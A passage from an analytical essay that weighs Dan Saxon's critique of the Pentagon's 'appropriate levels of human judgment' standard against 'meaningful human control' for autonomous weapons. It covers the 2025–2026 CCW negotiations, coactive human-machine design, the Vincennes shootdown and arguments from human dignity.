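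Saxon makes the opposite complaint about Horowitz and Scharre, that they demand and explain too little. They don't say how much a commander without a technical background must know to be "informed", or what a "conscious" decision is when people react to their instruments in an instant. They describe "sufficient" information as enough for an informed decision, which is circular. They explain "effective control" as understanding the weapon well enough to use it "appropriately", a word the Pentagon also leaves undefined. Saxon finds "effective control" confusing here because it is already an established term in international criminal law for a commander's power over subordinates.

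Some of this is quibbling, because the second component does test whether the information is enough to make the action lawful. But Saxon notices a real gap. Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible to find out what they are about to hit, while a standard that judges them "given what they know" could excuse a commander who never tried. He thinks Horowitz and Scharre may have set a lower standard than existing law does. The same worry applies to the Pentagon's reading of its own phrase as long as "informed" has no minimum.

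### Is human dignity any clearer?

Saxon sees that critics could call his own thesis vague too, because it rests on human dignity, which respected writers define in different ways. He concedes that dignity isn't "amenable to scientific precision". He answers that dignity, unlike "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", has been a foundational value of international law for generations. It underlies treaties and customary law, including the law of war, human rights law and international criminal law.

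This defends dignity's place in the law, but it doesn't make the idea easier to apply. Even opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about whose dignity is at stake, so a weapons designer will get little guidance from the word. Saxon agrees with the philosopher Peter Asaro and with Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, that killing by these weapons violates human dignity. But Asaro and Heyns are thinking mainly of the victim, whom a machine kills without reasons or any grasp of what a life is worth. Saxon considers this the wrong focus. He thinks the violation lies in people losing the chance to reason and develop judgment as machines take over.

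The answer also weakens his first objection. If a contested idea can guide the law because states have built on it for decades, then vagueness alone doesn't disqualify an idea. "Human control" might gain the same standing if states adopted and used it.

### The two standards side by side

| | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The US armed services and Defense Department agencies | Nobody yet; a treaty would bind the states that joined |
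| When the human part must occur | Unstated; the Pentagon accepts a decision before launch | Disputed; during the attack for Sharkey, at least once per attack for Roff and Moyes |
| What it covers | The use of force, mainly through weapon design | Individual attacks; Roff and Moyes add design and accountability |
| Legal force | An internal order that the department can rewrite | None as a phrase |
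| Does Phalanx pass? | Yes, on the Pentagon's reading | Not under Sharkey's conditions; probably under the other two versions |

### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

A person can have control without using judgment, like an operator who holds an abort switch all day and never thinks about the targets. They can also use judgment and then have no control. Israel's Harpy is a missile that patrols a wide area, finds enemy radars and destroys them. In Saxon's account, the last human decision is to launch it, although the manufacturer told him that a person is always in the loop when the weapon acquires targets. (Its own promotional material said that Harpy "operates autonomously".)

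The choice of word therefore affects which weapons are allowed. A duty of "control" could easily come to mean that someone must be able to intervene, which the Directive does not require. "Judgment" implies this less strongly, which is probably the main reason the United States prefers it.

Other governments have made the argument openly. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the experts' last session in Geneva, held from 31 August to 4 September. At that session, Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control". It said that treating the two as a single concept encourages people to imagine ongoing control while the weapon operates, whereas people can exercise judgment when they design the weapon, limit its mission or decide to activate it. Singapore objected to proposed wording under which people would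 keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation. It said that in air defence, threats arrive in seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between the two camps. It told the same session that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Control over effects seems a better test than either phrase alone. It would allow the use of Phalanx far from civilian traffic but not, in most cases, a swarm that searches a populated area for six hours.

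### The formula in the Geneva text

The Geneva drafts have paired "control" with "judgement" since at least early 2025, when Article 36 (2025) welcomed the link between legal compliance and "human control and judgement". By December, the draft had reversed the order to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair also moved the formula from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. By moving it, the chair in effect conceded Saxon's point that the phrase was not yet law, and offered it as something new.

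In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack either "meaningful human control" or the joint formula, and added that the description mattered more than the term.

At the final session the chair changed the formula again, to "control and human judgment". Israel and Britain supported the change. Britain argued that armed forces need other controls besides human ones, but that the judgment has to be human. Canada and Greece preferred the old word order but could accept the new one, and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both "control" and "judgment". The draft also allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh feared this would let their involvement become remote or procedural.

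When the delegates argued about where to put one adjective, they were disagreeing about whether people must be able to act once a weapon is running. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Saxon's view that semantics had taken over. His own prediction also depends on that question.

His complaint better fits what happened to the practical measures, which got less attention than the formula but would probably have more effect. The draft listed limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates, but gave no figures. The ICRC insisted that all the measures were required, while Canada said that existing law did not require them and that states did not have to apply them all together. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house used by soldiers, by contrast, is a lawful target only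 while they are using it, and a weapon may reach it after they have left and a family has moved back in.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, later confirmed in a United Nations transcript. Hours earlier, in another United Nations transcript, Türkiye had said that the references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and required no constant direct control, so the phrase was apparently still in the text then. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, reports that wording on human control had been dropped. Both accounts can be right, because "control and human judgment" no longer contains the words "human control".

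The report also comes closer to the Directive on definitions. The chair explained before its adoption that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A general class of targets, within which the weapon chooses, doesn't count. The 2023 Directive makes almost the same distinction. But the Geneva text classifies a weapon by what it can do, not by what its users intend, so a missile that could search for any ship of a certain type would apparently fall under the definition even if its crew sent it after one flotilla. This would remove some of the ambiguity that Saxon complained about.

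### What states agreed in November 2026

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, states instead pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years and left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and Russia's resistance weakened the outcome. A diplomat from a country in favour of new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

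The agreement does not oblige the United States to change the Directive. Even if the eventual rules keep the phrase "control and human judgment", the United States could accept them and keep its own standard if it interprets the phrase as Israel does, with design, mission limits and the decision to activate counting as enough.

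## Coactive design, the alternative Saxon prefers

Engineers will have to build weapons that fit whatever wording governments adopt, and neither "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor "meaningful human control" specifies how. In the published summary of his chapter, Saxon compares the Pentagon's standard with coactive design, an approach from robotics that treats people and machines as interdependent members of a team. He gives the details in his thesis.

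Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design at a Florida research institute and Delft University of Technology. Saxon cites them for the view that it works better for autonomous weapons than a focus on phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". He is extending their work, because the paper he cites is about robots in general and argues against ranking machines by their level of autonomy.

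### The trouble with levels

The best-known ranking has ten levels and comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated underwater robots in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts once a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The military's categories of human in, on and out of the loop are a cruder version of the same scale.

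Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels to describe a single step in a task, but later researchers applied them to whole systems. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A car that can follow an empty road by itself is autonomous at that task, even if it can't handle traffic. The Pentagon's labels have much the same problem.

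The order of the levels can also mislead. A computer that narrows the options down to a few is at level 3, near the human end of the scale. But if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, the computer may have made most of the decision by filtering them. A swarm that finds forty vehicles and shows its operator five would be rated level 3, which is low enough to seem reassuring.

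### How designers apply the method

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set out a procedure. Designers split a job into small tasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each one takes. They then rate how well each member of the team could do the task alone, and whether another member could help. Sometimes the help is essential, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object by itself. Sometimes it is only useful, like a warning that it has started to rain. The designers choose which kinds of help to support, and build in three properties so that the help can actually happen:

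- Each partner can observe what matters about the other's state, the task and the surroundings, and can interpret it.
- Each can predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Each can direct the other, by commands or by something milder such as a warning.

One of their examples is a robot that cannot always tell whether it can drive over an obstacle. It sends its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. For this to work, the operator has to see the obstacle, the robot has to send the question reliably before it moves on, and the answer has to affect where it goes. If no answer comes in time, the robot decides for itself.

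That last rule is harmless among rocks, but in a weapon it might be the most important design choice. Two weapons could have identical screens even if one holds fire when nobody answers and the other attacks.

### What the evidence shows

The group tested the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rubble, drive a car and connect a hose. DARPA restricted communications to encourage autonomy, but Johnson and colleagues accepted a penalty for communicating more and kept their operator closely involved. They came first of 26 teams, with 52 points out of 60, while the runners-up had 39.

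Their work on the hose shows why. They first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it automatically. This kept failing because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to. They then let the operator see each step in advance and change, repeat or skip it. In the contest, 8 of the 50 recorded sequences still failed, and the team recovered from all 8.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled test of the method, since the teams' software differed in many other ways. The operators also had up to thirty minutes per attempt and faced no enemy.

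In an earlier, better controlled experiment, described in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) asked 24 students, each with a software partner, to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Neither partner could see the other, or any room except the one they were in. Every student played with four versions of the partner. The first needed an order for each small action. The second combined some of these actions, and the third could search for a colour by itself. The fourth needed only one order, which was to achieve the goal. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues later matched the first version to the bottom of Sheridan's scale and the fourth to the top.

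The software never made a mistake, but it reported only that it had finished a task. As it became more autonomous, the students had less work but knew less about what it was doing. The fourth version blocked them at doorways far more often than the others. Fifteen students thought their team did best with the third version, and only four chose the fourth.

The effect on speed is much less clear. Average times were fastest at the middle levels of autonomy, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues note that 83 percent of the students were not fastest with the most autonomous partner, but with four versions, chance alone would give 75 percent.

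The experiment also didn't include a version that shared what it had seen or coordinated its plans, so the results show what can go wrong without coactive design but not how much coactive design would help. Still, the combination of less work and less awareness should worry anyone who relies on a supervisor to watch a weapon, because the supervisor may have plenty of time to step in but not realize that they should.

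### How far the Directive already goes

The Directive's central clause describes what people must be able to do, and an engineer could comply with it by using coactive design to build machines that let them do it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also has interface rules that correspond roughly to the three properties of coactive design and are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets.

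| Property | What the Directive requires | What a coactive design could add |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Transparent feedback on the system's status | Why the software picked this target, and how confident the identification is |
| Predict | An interface trained operators readily understand, for instance one that shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's | Notice of the next action, early enough to respond |
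| Direct | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Ways to correct one step without switching the function off |

The Directive also calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel could be engineers in an office rather than the operator. Its interface rules help the operator understand and control the weapon, but they don't call for software that detects when the operator has misunderstood something.

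### Which decisions stay with people

In his thesis, Saxon proposes how to divide work between the people and machines in a team. He argues that people should decide whenever military necessity and humanity conflict, including when judging proportionality and making the final choice of precautions to spare civilians. Machines can gather data, calculate expected damage and combine information to identify people and objects as friendly or hostile. He also sees no need for human involvement in decisions that call for automatic, instinctive behaviour, such as those in close-quarters combat.

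The principle is sensible, but the boundary is hard to maintain. An estimate of expected damage is half of a proportionality judgment, so a commander who can't question the estimate makes only part of the decision. Saxon makes a similar complaint about the F-35, whose computers combine the data and leave the pilot unable to tell whether the result is right.

Close-quarters combat seems a particularly bad example. Saxon says in the same chapter that launching an autonomous weapon that cannot recognize surrender would be unlawful, and soldiers often try to surrender at close quarters. In a footnote, he describes how face-to-face encounters in First World War trenches provoked hair-trigger reactions that made surrendering dangerous. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, would keep AI out of such decisions too.

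### What went wrong on the Vincennes

The *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Saxon, citing the Pentagon's investigation, counts the crew's misreading of the ship's Aegis combat system among the causes.

By his division of work, the roles were right: the machine supplied the correct fact, and people decided whether to fire.

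Coactive design sets a harder test, because a partner has to be able to interpret a signal as well as receive it. Johnson and colleagues' model also lets a machine make up for a person's errors, where earlier models mostly had the person making up for the machine's. If the *Vincennes* had been designed this way, its officers might have entered their reading of the aircraft's course, and the system might have sounded a warning when "descending" did not match the radar track. No one can know whether a frightened crew would have listened. But the case shows that a good design needs a way to challenge the crew's mistakes as well as a human veto over the machine.

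### Can design slow weapons down?

Saxon wants more from coactive design than its inventors did. One of the thesis's four main propositions is that coactive design must slow autonomous weapons enough for people to reason about their use and comply with the law.

Coactive design does not by itself slow a machine down. Johnson and colleagues wanted their robot to perform well, and when a person was too slow to help, they left the task to software. In the DARPA contest, signals took at least half a second to reach the robot, so the operator could do little to help it keep its balance. The team therefore worked on better walking software. A designer who applied the same reasoning to a ship's gun facing twenty missiles would automate the firing. Weapons will be slower only if someone first decides that human judgment is worth a loss of speed.

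Saxon expects military pressure to reduce the opportunities to apply coactive design, like those to apply the two rival phrases, "to very little or nothing". He quotes an American colonel who wrote that speed is the main consideration in automation: "The better the automated system, the faster we can accomplish the mission." Coactive design could therefore fail for the same reason as the Pentagon's standard.

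Saxon wants states to verify at the design stage that people and machines depend on each other and that the weapon can comply with international law, because research decisions made now shape what armed forces can do decades later. States would do this in the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires. He says reviewers should start when a weapon is still a concept, bring in computer scientists and engineers, and insist on a coactive design for complex decisions about values.

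This is an improvement on checking a finished weapon, when a redesign would be expensive. But reviewers probably could not insist on coactive design. Article 36 requires them to ask whether the law prohibits a weapon, and no rule prohibits one for lacking a coactive design. Saxon objected to Sharkey's conditions on similar grounds. He argues that, with the artificial intelligence of 2016, autonomous weapons could not lawfully make proportionality judgments without human teamwork. But he expects the technology to improve, and then only his argument from dignity would support requiring coactive design.

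Each state also conducts its own reviews and does not have to show the results to a rival. By 2006, only nine states had told the Red Cross that they had a review procedure. Suppose two hostile navies both build in a pause for human judgment. Each would gain by secretly removing it, and each would fear that the other already had. An inspector can count missiles, but the pause is a few lines of software that a navy could delete the day after the inspection. The Directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially, but the government would be reviewing its own change, possibly in the middle of a war.

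Verification at the design stage can therefore work without an agreement only if a state has its own reasons to keep people involved. It sometimes does, because acting hastily can lead a force to shoot down its own aircraft or waste missiles on decoys, and a coactive design might prevent some of these mistakes.

It can also make time for judgment by adding people instead of slowing the weapon. The hypothetical swarm described earlier reported 300 possible targets an hour. If each needs two minutes of thought, that is 600 minutes of work an hour, which would take ten supervisors. Armed forces could provide ten supervisors, and the arrangement could work if the radio links held. More staff would not help much against missiles that arrive in 50 seconds or an enemy who jams the links, and a state that gave up speed would need some assurance that its rivals had done the same.

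### Whose dignity is at stake?

The legal case may weaken as software improves, so Saxon's argument relies heavily on his claim that the dignity at stake belongs to people who lose the chance to develop their judgment, not to the machine's victims. He rejects the view that victims are owed a reason, arguing that soldiers have never had to give their enemies one and that civilians who die in a proportionate attack rarely learn why.

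He developed this into a book, *Fighting Machines* (2022), which bases the argument on the dignity of the soldiers, commanders and police officers who would otherwise make the decisions left to machines. The book keeps the thesis's practical conclusion that weapons should be designed for teamwork between people and machines.

An obvious difficulty is that Saxon is protecting the dignity of the people who use the weapons, while civilians are most at risk. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a human crew, it would be hard to justify the additional deaths to the victims' families by saying that the crew needed practice. Saxon considers a version of this objection in his thesis. He accepts that autonomous weapons might sometimes comply with the law better than soldiers, and that dignity might then even demand their use. But he replies that only a commander with trained judgment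 can recognize those occasions, and that commanders won't develop such judgment if autonomous weapons become the norm. This is a good reason to keep commanders in practice, but a weaker reason to have them decide when the machine is known to be better.

Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, argues the opposing case in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He says that critics of these weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls fear and anger. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that real soldiers are not like that. He is answering critics in general, not Saxon in particular, and his evidence does not refute the claim that people lose something when they stop making hard decisions. It does strengthen the case against acting on that claim, because civilians would suffer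 from the soldiers' errors.

Heller's argument is weaker against coactive design, which does not require an ideal soldier. The crew of the *Vincennes* were the kind of people he describes, and a designer who expected them to misread a screen under stress would have had good reason to add a check.
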